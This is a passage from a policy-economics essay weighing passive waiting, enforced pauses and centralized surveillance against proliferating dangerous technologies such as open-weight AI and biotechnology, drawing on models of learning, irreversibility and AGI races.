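This is a good reason not to assume that all proliferation is permanent, but it gives little support to passive waiting. Tacit knowledge disappears only if people stop practicing, and under passive waiting they continue. The argument better supports an enforced pause that lasts long enough for experts to retire. It also applies poorly to AI models, because a model's skills are stored in its weights and are copied along with them. Tacit knowledge would still matter to anyone training a new model or handling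 microbes in a laboratory.

Physical bottlenecks slow AI too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, as a scarce input that states could track and keep from terrorists. Computing capacity also differs widely between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But a chip shortage makes it harder to train new models or run many copies than to use one existing model. The bottleneck is also easing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

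Governments can tighten the bottleneck deliberately. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because chips might be diverted, the rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

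Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The new rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works, but it might lengthen the delay before the next capability becomes public, because Chinese developers make several of the leading open-weight models. It protects an American lead over China, which is a different aim from keeping weapons away from terrorists. Controls of this kind can delay future proliferation, though with drawbacks, but they cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

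### Does the spread also build defenses?

Advocates of open models reply that defenders can use whatever spreads, so waiting might improve the decentralized option while it weakens the centralized one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and that Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

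Theory allows for both views. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarize a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which extra investment by both sides favors attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. When investment is low, an attacker will probably find a flaw that the defender has missed. But any fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough could find them all. The spread of AI could therefore make software more dangerous at first and safer later.

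Murphy and Stone doubt that most organizations will get to the safer stage on their own. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many companies increase their security spending only after an attack. Epoch AI's work with Firefox shows why such delays matter. GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the fixes were public before users could install them, even users who install every update immediately would have been exposed.

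In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI will help. The timing of access is one factor people can influence. AISI treats the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models. A delay of four to seven months could be enough for a large technology company but may be too short for a hospital or a water plant.

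In biology, defense spreads less easily than attack. A dangerous sequence can reach the whole world in a day, while workers have to install air filters one building at a time. Open knowledge helps people design vaccines and sensors, but someone still has to pay to make and distribute them, and passive waiting includes no plan for that.

Another weakness of the reply is that spread helps decentralized defense most where defenders can turn new knowledge into protection, which is where centralized security was least necessary. Where offense has a lasting advantage, spread gives defenders little and weakens centralized security, the one alternative that might have worked. So waiting could improve decentralized defense in most cases and still leave the world worse prepared for the case that would justify surveillance.

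### When waiting is a commitment

For any particular technology, passive waiting commits the world to proliferation if all of these conditions hold:

- The capability is spreading, and people cannot take back what has spread or make it obsolete within a reasonable time.
- Attackers need nothing else that an authority could realistically control.
- Capability will spread too far for surveillance to be reliable before anyone who starts after a warning could finish building it.
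- Decentralized defenses will not be good enough by then.

If any of these conditions fails, people who wait still have a useful choice later. The second has failed for nuclear weapons since 1945 because fissile material has remained scarce. The third fails if surveillance becomes so cheap and quick to install that governments can wait for a clear threat.

AI hacking partly meets the first condition. Each open release is permanent, but software repairs may reduce the danger of any one model, and defenders have at least some chance of keeping up. By waiting, governments have already lost the ability to control particular models, but they have not yet committed themselves to permanent insecurity. Biology may be more serious. DNA synthesis is still a point of control, so the second condition does not hold, but if that control were lost while AI supplied the skill that attackers now lack, defenses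 would be slow to catch up.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is less severe for narrow measures, such as screening DNA orders, than for a surveillance system. Governments could relax the screening if it proved unnecessary, but a surveillance system might outlast the reasons for building it.

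## What waiting can teach, and at what risk

Waiting has quasi-option value only if people learn something that could change their decision. In the dam example, that information arrives whatever the planner does with the valley. With dangerous technology, what people learn depends on whether they let time pass, let the technology spread, or study it deliberately.

### Time, spread and research

Some facts emerge only with time. A harmful side effect may take years to appear, and defenders may not know for years whether a repair has worked. An enforced pause lets people learn such things without adding to the danger, but it delays the technology's benefits. It also reveals little about more advanced technology that nobody has built. Under passive waiting, the technology keeps spreading, so people learn more but also take more risk.

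Letting a technology spread shows what attackers and defenders actually do with it. Tests can establish that an AI model is able to find flaws in software, but only its release shows how many criminals will use it and how quickly hospitals will install fixes. Learning this way can do great harm, because if attackers turn out to have the advantage, they will already have the technology.

Deliberate research can answer some questions more safely. For example, engineers can release harmless particles in a building with air filters and measure how many reach other rooms. Research on offense is riskier, because learning how easily someone could make a pathogen may involve learning how to make it. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs" in technology,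 and that secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years' head start for protective technology could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. Studying defense first therefore makes sense. If filters and vaccines would work against any plausible pathogen, we have less need to know how easy the pathogens are to make.

### Learning as time passes

Economists disagree about how fast people should adopt a risky technology, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that raises growth in every sector of the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Any disaster would arrive at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each sector using it at that time may be unable to give it up. Every year without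 a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later.

In their example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster. It would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. The pace is slow partly because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. After 20 such years, the probability that a disaster is still to come has fallen only to about 8%.

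If the technology raises growth to 3.8% instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when misused, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with very large future benefits. This result holds only if the damages are large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favors earlier adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman make two simplifying assumptions that matter for proliferation. The first is that people learn nothing from adoption; they leave the study of experiments in a few sectors to future work. If spreading a technology reveals its dangers, the case for going slowly is weaker than their model implies. The second is that adoption does not make a disaster more likely, which understates the case for going slowly if each additional person with access to a dangerous technique raises the chance of an attack.

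### Learning by spreading the technology

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harm by using the technology. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability that a regulator finds out after the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place.

An invented example uses his assumptions, without discounting. Full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, but it has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. The expected damage is 10.5 per period, more than the benefit, so a regulator who could learn nothing would not allow the technology.

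- If adoption is reversible, the regulator should allow it everywhere at once. This loses 0.5 on average in the first period but reveals the truth. The regulator then keeps the technology only if it is harmless, which brings 10 in 65% of cases, so the average gain over both periods is 6.
- If adoption is irreversible, full adoption loses 1 over the two periods, because the regulator can't act on the news. Adopting in half of the economy gains 1 on average. If harm appears, the other half can still avoid it, and if none appears, the regulator can extend the technology to everyone.

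When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious but can lead a pessimistic one to try some adoption. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", which needs no adoption and so gives no reason to adopt early. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) also find that gradual investment can be best when investing more speeds up learning.

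Gans mainly considers harms that society would survive and could respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument for early adoption is much weaker for a technique that could kill millions, because the first clear sign of harm might be the attack itself. Partial adoption may also be impossible, because publishing a technique makes it available everywhere.

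### Technology Speed Limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses a path across a graph with time on the horizontal axis and the level of a technology, meaning how far the firm has developed or deployed it, on the vertical axis. Moving either up or to the right brings more information. A month of wide deployment and ten years of narrow deployment may provide different information. Even evidence from both might not be enough to predict the effects of ten years of wide deployment, because some side effects appear only with both scale and time.

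A firm can scale the technology up or stop expanding it, but it cannot scale it back. If it holds back now, it can still expand later, and it can act on any bad news that arrives before then. Holding back also delays any benefits.

The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it gets a disproportionate share of the gains or does not bear all the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The regulator can choose among taxes, subsidies and caps.

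The regulator sets the speed limit by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information. The firm may go slower than this but not faster. The limit adapts to the evidence. For example, it might be 2 units this year, then rise to 5 next year if nothing worrying appears or stay at 2 if something does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee. To compare policies, they look at how each would perform, on average, with the firm whose knowledge and preferences make it turn out worst. The proof has two parts:

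- The firm might know no more than the regulator does. In that case, no policy can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.
- The speed limit always does at least this well. If the firm keeps up with the cap, society gets the regulator's chosen path. If the firm goes slower, it has a reason, such as a bad test result that it has kept secret. Since the firm is keener on risk than society is, whatever persuades it to hold back is good for society too.

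The regulator can thus benefit from the firm's bad news even if the firm never shares it. Despite this guarantee, the speed limit is not always the best policy, because it needlessly delays the technology's benefits when the firm has good private evidence that the technology is safe.

The other result concerns whether the regulator would keep to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never finds an alternative that would do at least as well in every case it still considers possible and better in some. If there are finitely many technology levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee.

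Any rival policy with the same guarantee must have the same cap and let the firm expand up to it without a net penalty. It can differ only in its taxes and payments below the cap. Some of these would reward the firm for expanding, and the regulator would later want to remove them so that a firm with bad news had less reason to continue. A plain cap needs no such revision, so the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance.

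These results offer some support for an enforced pause that loosens in stages as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that both results hold if society can make a bad technology safe over time and doing so is harder once the technology is more advanced or widespread. Decentralized defense fits here because people could use the time gained to work on vaccines, filters and secure software.

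The results apply less well to proliferation among unknown people. The firm in the model may care too little about harm, but it does not want to cause it. A terrorist does want to cause harm, so anything that makes him slow down may be bad for society. The regulator must also be able to see and stop anyone who exceeds the cap. That may be possible with a few large AI developers, but not with a technique that anyone can download.

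### Limited trials

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a limited trial. The company can't recover the cost of full deployment, and the installed system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. Waiting or running a trial lets the company see how good AI becomes before committing. The trial costs something, but it makes the company better at using AI later.

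In one illustration, where an installed system captures 20% of later progress, the trial is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system captures 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The units are arbitrary, and Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, does not present the numbers as estimates of actual returns.

A trial is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. An impressive demonstration that teaches nothing of lasting use does not meet this condition. Trials of air filters in schools could meet it, since builders would learn to install the filters even if the trials did not establish how well the filters work in a pandemic.

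A surveillance trial is harder to justify. A city could test how well cameras detect dangerous acts, but the cameras and the agency running them might remain after the trial ends. The trial also wouldn't show whether people could dismantle a worldwide system. If a trial gives a dangerous technique to a few people who can copy it, the risk isn't limited to the trial.

The models differ as much about irreversibility as about learning:

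| Model | How people learn | What is irreversible | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | From time without a disaster | Some sectors' use of the technology, once a disaster occurs | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans | By using the technology, or in a lab | Either nothing or all adoption, as separate cases | Adopt early if use teaches and is reversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | From both time and scale | Every increase in the technology's level | Cap growth and adapt the cap to the evidence |
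| Tewari | By watching progress and building skills | The money spent on full deployment | Run a trial if it builds lasting skills |

### When the evidence is the catastrophe

In all of these models, people survive to use what they learn. The hard case is when the catastrophe itself is the only decisive evidence. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare this to skating away from the shore on thinning ice, which starts to crack at some point but breaks only later. In their model, the planner can observe the break but not the crack.

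They define the "legacy" of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose there is a 30% chance that publishing a set of techniques has made a catastrophe inevitable, with an average delay of ten years. Under their assumptions about delay, the legacy is still 28% after one year without a catastrophe. It falls to 14% after ten such years and 2% after thirty, provided that nobody publishes anything more dangerous.

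How reassuring survival is therefore depends on when the risks were taken. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) compare two histories with the same accumulated risk. Survival is good evidence that no threshold has been crossed if most of the risk built up long ago, but almost no evidence if it rose sharply only recently. This weakens Koh and Sanguanmoo's view that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. They hold it partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, but some harms may not have had time to appear.

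Each year without a catastrophe can only make the risk look smaller. If a planner would not build global surveillance on present evidence, quiet years will only confirm that choice, and a catastrophe that leaves nothing to protect would reveal the danger too late to act. With no other source of information, the quasi-option value of waiting is therefore zero for this planner. A planner who would otherwise build surveillance now can still learn something useful by waiting, because enough quiet years might show that surveillance is unnecessary.

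A larger legacy can justify either more caution or less. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably coming should take more risks and enjoy the benefits while they last if little can be done to limit the damage. If retreating would limit the damage, the planner should retreat, then may advance again after enough quiet time. Nobody can retreat from published knowledge in the same way, but filters and vaccine factories could still reduce the damage, so it would be premature to give up on caution.

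Near misses can reveal danger while people can still act. Suppose there are on average ten serious attempts at mass killing a year if the world is offense-dominant and one a year if it is not, and 1% of attempts succeed in either case. A planner who starts at 50–50 and knows only that a year passed without a catastrophe should lower the probability of offense dominance to about 48%. Counting failed attempts is far more informative. There is a 97% chance of at least five failed attempts in a year if the world is offense-dominant, and less than a 1% chance if it is not.

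But someone has to detect the failures and report them. DNA companies could record suspicious orders, and laboratories could report accidents, without everyone having to wear a camera. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) find that a planner who wants people to adopt a new technology should still disclose bad news promptly, but delay good news so that fewer people wait to learn from others. Reporting bad news promptly is at least as important when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

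Near misses can also mislead, since a foiled attack may show that attackers are capable, that defenses work, or both. There may also be no near misses. In ecology, *Early warning signals* (2013) explains that a large outside shock or a chance event within a system can cause an abrupt change without warning. A sudden discovery, like the easily made nuclear weapons Bostrom imagines, could do the same. Controlled tests of defenses are therefore useful even when no attacks have occurred, although real attackers may adapt in ways that testers do not.

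### Evidence that would change nothing

A study can change a planner's beliefs and still have no value for the decision at hand. Suppose a planner gives offense dominance a 10% probability and would centralize only if it rose above 30%. A study that is right 70% of the time, whether or not offense dominates, would either raise the probability to 21% or lower it to 5%. The planner would hold off on centralizing in both cases, so the study has no value for this decision. But two such studies with independent errors could be worth something together, because the probability would rise to 38% if both pointed to offense dominance.

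Forecasts of engineered pandemics are a real example. Clancy uses a tournament in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. By the end, the median forecast that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, at some point by 2100, was 10% among specialists and 4% among superforecasters. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply about 20 times as much yearly mortality from the new dangers of biotechnology as the superforecasters' forecasts do.

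In his model, if civilization is certain to survive, that disagreement does not affect whether to speed up science. Faster science is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 0.15% to yearly mortality, and both groups forecast much less than that. Learning which group was right about mortality would therefore have no value for this decision.

The disagreement between specialists and superforecasters about extinction could change the answer. The specialists' implied yearly risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figure makes faster science undesirable if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more. Research that helped settle the disagreement about extinction could be valuable even if it left the first one unresolved.

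## Who would use the information, and would they use it well

The dam planner owns the valley, so nobody else can build there while the botanists work, and the person who decided to wait for their report is the one who reads it. In the choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense, several states would be waiting at once, each afraid that another might move first. The people who eventually decide may be less capable or less well-meaning than those who chose to wait, and they may have to decide in an emergency. Any of these problems could make good information much less useful.

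### Rivals who might move first

If two firms can claim the same prize and the second gets nothing, each wants to act just before the other. One of them therefore invests as soon as the project is barely profitable, and the value of waiting disappears.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that competition doesn't always have this effect. In the model, two firms can each pay to start research aimed at the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Success comes at random, so the firm that starts first may still lose. If starting first is enough of an advantage, one firm starts early and the other follows later. Otherwise both may wait longer than a firm with no competitor would, because neither wants to set off a patent race.

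Greater uncertainty makes joint waiting more likely, because it raises the value of the option both firms hold. The table applies Weeds's formulas to an invented case in which each project has a 2% chance of success per year, the discount rate is 4% and the patent's value has no trend. The last three columns give the patent's value when a firm starts, as a multiple of the research cost.

| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | Firm with no rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
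|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

At 20% volatility, fear of the rival makes the first firm start too early, while at 40% both firms wait. At 40%, they could still start early if each expected the other to, but both do better by waiting, so Weeds considers waiting the more reasonable prediction.

Uncertainty about the offense-defense balance might make rival states hold back in the same way. But each firm in the model can see when the other starts and has time to respond, while states would not see a rival start a secret weapons program. If success follows investment almost immediately, the second firm cannot catch up, and the first invests as soon as it expects to break even.

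### When ruin falls on everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a ruinous mistake won't make states slow down if the ruin would fall on everyone, no matter who causes it. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy gets the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer equally if it isn't.

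Let V be the value of the prize, p the probability that the system is safe, K the cost of deploying it, C the cost of ruin to each state, and s the loser's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

Leading = (1 − s)pV − (1 − p)C − K

Following = spV − (1 − p)C

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − p)C, is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

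V > K / [(1 − 2s)p]

and C does not appear in this threshold.

Suppose K is 10, p is 80%, C is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each state will deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, although its expected payoff from deploying is positive only above 37.5. The combined expected payoff for the two states is positive only above 62.5, because ruin harms both. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If C were 200, the states would still deploy at 12.5, but the region would extend to 62.5.

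Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The harm from retaliation is therefore a reason only against striking, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning and persuade states to cooperate, as some people hope, because a higher estimate of C does not change the threshold. A warning could even speed up the race if each state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Each state would then think that leading also reduces the chance of ruin, and the worse the ruin, the stronger its reason to go first.

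Tan thinks a warning would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through either private liability or prize-sharing. Under private liability, a developer posts money in advance and loses it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. Under prize-sharing, a treaty guarantees the loser part of the gains. The table applies Tan's formulas to the same example and, like them, treats the liability as a cost that the leader bears if the system proves unsafe.

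| Change to the example | Value of the prize at which a state deploys |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Ruin costs 200 instead of 100 | 12.5 |
| Each state thinks its rival's system is only 70% safe | Any positive value |
| Both states think any system is only 40% safe | 25 |
| Liability of 50 | 25 |
| Liability of 200 | 62.5 |
| Loser gets 25% of the prize | 25 |
| Loser gets 40% of the prize | 62.5 |

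The fourth row suggests that Tan is too pessimistic about warnings. A disaster could teach both states that failure is harmful and also that their systems are less safe than they thought. They would then wait for a larger prize, because they would be less likely to get it. The effect is modest, though. At 40% safety, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 175.

Liability would have to be twice the cost of ruin to one state to raise the threshold to 62.5. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much if the ruin were global, but he thinks a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. A more basic problem is that an authority able to collect the money from the two most powerful states would already have much of the power that centralized security requires. Prize-sharing has a similar weakness, since a winner who dominated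 everyone else could refuse to pay.

### Does the winner take everything?

Tan's result depends heavily on the loser getting almost nothing. In the example, a loser's share of 25% doubles the threshold. So far, second place in AI has been worth a good deal, since open-weight models have usually matched closed ones within a year. Tan expects AGI to be different because it could improve itself, which might turn a short lead into permanent dominance. That is possible, but he assumes it rather than deriving it.

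The comparison also omits the case in which neither state deploys. With a prize of 30 in the original example, leading has an expected payoff of −6 and following −20, but if both states hold back, each gets 0. The potential loss from ruin makes leading worse than waiting, so a state that trusts its rival to wait should wait too. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that stable cooperation is possible when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He replies that their model describes states that have not yet started to race, whereas his takes the rival's acceleration as given.

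The harm from ruin cancels out of a state's decision only when the state expects its rival to deploy if it does not. Restraint can still break down if both states expect the prize to grow until one of them will want to deploy. Each then has a reason to move slightly earlier than the other, so the date of deployment keeps getting earlier.

Monitoring could help by showing each state that its rival is still years away. But Tan warns that it could backfire near the end of the race, when a state that sees it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants governments to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

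Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) is more hopeful about restraint. It argues that leaders in both the United States and China would probably dislike an economy that doubled in size every six months, since they have the most to lose from upheaval. If one country sped up, the other's spies would probably find out and it could respond, which makes cooperation easier than if each country made a single all-or-nothing choice. Sharing should also appeal to the country in the lead, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

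Rivalry could affect centralized security too, although none of these models covers it. The first state to build a worldwide surveillance system might write its rules and see everyone else's secrets. A government with serious doubts about surveillance might therefore build the system anyway to stop a rival from doing so. But everyone would benefit from preventing a catastrophe, so states might prefer to let someone else pay. Sharing control of the system would probably reduce the fear of being second and increase the temptation to let others pay.

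### The people who decide later

Even without rivals, the planner who waits has to leave the decision to someone. Advocates of reducing extinction risk sometimes argue that survival keeps humanity's options open, because our wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space, and can leave it alone if settlement would do more harm than good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider option value a weak argument for reducing extinction risk, though they favor reducing it for other reasons. To use the option well, future people would have to know more than we do and be reasonably unselfish. But most of the expected harm probably lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would, so the option is worth least in the futures where people most need it. If careful and generous people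 are in charge, they will probably have avoided the worst outcomes already.

The same problem applies to ending surveillance. Suppose a surveillance system has turned out to be a mistake. There is a 90% chance that the mistake is mild and removing the system would gain 20, and a 10% chance that it is severe and removing the system would gain 1,000. Officials would remove a mildly harmful system 90% of the time, but the rulers who run a severely harmful one would give it up only 1% of the time. The option to remove the system is then worth 17.2. Multiplying the average chance of removal (81%) by the average gain (118) gives about 96, which is more than five times too high.

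Bad decision-makers can also give an option negative value. In Traeger's example of a project that costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0, waiting to learn is worth 0.45. Let q be the probability that whoever decides later will use the information well. If those who would use it badly would build regardless of the news, waiting is worth 0.45q. If they would build only when the project is bad, waiting is worth 0.9 × (q − 0.5), which is negative when q is below 0.5. A dictator, for example, might use an option left open to centralize for reasons unrelated to preventing catastrophe.

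However, this objection is about the worst of many possible futures. A later government may be at least as capable and well-meaning as the present one and know more about vaccines, sensors and attackers, in which case the option keeps its value. Future people may also discover new moral considerations, which is another reason not to settle everything for them.

If a government builds global surveillance today, bad successors will inherit a working system, whereas if it waits, they would have to build one themselves, which would take years and give their opponents time to resist. The risk of future tyrants is therefore at least as strong a reason against centralizing now as against waiting. But if later governments would be too weak or divided to agree on protection even after clear evidence that they needed it, present governments have a better reason to act themselves.

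People today can also influence who decides later. Forethought treats preventing autocracy as one of the main ways to keep options open. It suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that several branches of government oversee its use, and that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. These measures would make later information more useful whether or not surveillance turned out to be necessary.

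### Building in calm or in panic

A well-meaning government can still decide badly if it is frightened. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system planned in calm times may be safer than one built in a panic. The frightened governments in his "easy nukes" scenario might execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. If the public accepts drastic measures after nuclear attacks, as Bostrom expects, it would be least likely to insist on safeguards when the system is being built.

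Building a surveillance system early leaves more time for abuse and creates the risk of what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism. It may also be unnecessary, because the crisis may never come. Suppose a system built in a panic would do three times as much harm through abuse as one built in calm. Leaving aside the protection either would provide, building early reduces the expected harm from abuse only if the chance of a crisis exceeds one in three.

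Bostrom's argument assumes that safeguards designed in calm times would survive a crisis, which depends on the institutions that protect them. A frightened government could remove the safeguards from the system it already has, and would then have the worse system sooner than if it had to build one. If the chance of a crisis is 50%, building early reduces the expected harm only if the safeguards have a better than even chance of surviving it.

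The Patriot Act gives both sides some support. Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with only one senator voting against it, and its broad powers later provided the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. But even in their haste, legislators put expiry dates on many of its surveillance powers as a safeguard.

Governments could also agree early on who would control an emergency surveillance system, what it could record and when it would have to shut down, but leave installing the cameras until later. Compared with a finished system, this would leave less for a future government to abuse but would also save less time, so it suits threats that give months of warning better than those that give days.

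### What an enforced pause requires

An enforced pause on a dangerous line of research would not avoid the choice between building centralized security too early and building it too late. To stop the whole world from pursuing the research, an authority would need to find out who was working on it and be able to make them stop, even in countries that objected. These are much the same powers as those of centralized security, which the pause was supposed to postpone.

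The power needed to enforce a pause depends on what is being paused. Forethought suggests that countries could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations built each year. Factories and power stations are hard to hide, so inspectors could check compliance without watching ordinary people. Forethought expects limits on software progress to be much harder to enforce. A pause on research that needs only a laptop or a small laboratory would be harder still to enforce, and might require something close to Bostrom's freedom tags.

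Two of Forethought's other proposals rely on a few powerful actors. In one, a country or coalition that was far enough ahead could slow down at the critical moment without losing its lead. In the other, a single international project could develop AGI at its own pace. Forethought warns that either could create one extremely powerful entity and increase the risk of autocracy, so it prefers versions that divide power, such as a coalition of democracies or a fully global project. Otherwise, a pause could create a central authority that nobody had decided the world should have.

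The power to enforce a pause might also remain after it is no longer needed. This is less likely with a cap that loosens as evidence arrives, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, than with a complete halt, because people can see what would end the cap.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a much longer pause. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, on a period in which civilization works out what is ultimately valuable. The institute suggests this might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a pause of centuries or more, and William MacAskill has mentioned perhaps a million years.

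In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection would require a world government. Many small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, and the regime might last forever. Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time may be possible.

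One reply in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that a long reflection would be better than the likely alternatives, such as AGI destroying humanity. Another is that people lived with very little change for most of history, so a static society is not unnatural. That history makes the proposal seem more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would never end the reflection.

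A more important reply is that the reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that cannot be reversed even in principle. A participant who shares Hanson's view answers that almost nothing except total extinction is irreversible if one ignores cost. This is a difficulty for any pause, because a strict definition of irreversibility would permit nearly everything, including a surveillance state that people could in theory overthrow, while a loose one would forbid much of ordinary life. The economics suggests a middle course of restricting changes that people would probably not find worth reversing even if they proved to be mistakes.

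It is also unclear whether people would think well during such a pause. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. If so, waiting could make the eventual decision worse. *The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from the opposite worry, that people are already too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to build very powerful technology, and don't realize it. It concludes that fixing these flaws will take a long time and may not succeed.

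A pause to learn about the offense-defense balance could be much shorter, because it would not have to last until philosophers agreed. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article suggests a decades-long moratorium on transformative AI while ordinary progress against poverty and disease continues. That is closer to the limited slowing that Hanson considers possible. But another participant doubts that governments could hold back anything people strongly want for themselves, such as a treatment for aging.

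### Choosing when to decide

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people should deliberately postpone some irreversible decisions and bring others forward to change how they are made. One of its examples closely resembles the choice about surveillance. In it, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth, and governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the world government would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%.

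The expected value of the future is 99% of its no-risk value without the world government and 95% with it, so the world government is the worse choice. It would be better if the risk of extinction were above 5%. Forethought uses the example to show that avoiding catastrophe is not the only thing that matters in the long run. The example also shows why governments might want to postpone the decision, since a better estimate of the risk could reverse it.

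Forethought recommends that new institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless governments reauthorize them, so that they don't become permanent by default. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Forethought's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first agreements were temporary.

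An expiry date partly answers Hanson's worry about vetoes, because a small group could not stop a pause from ending. But a small group could end a pause that the world still needed by blocking its renewal. And as Section 702 showed, what a law authorized does not necessarily stop when the law expires.

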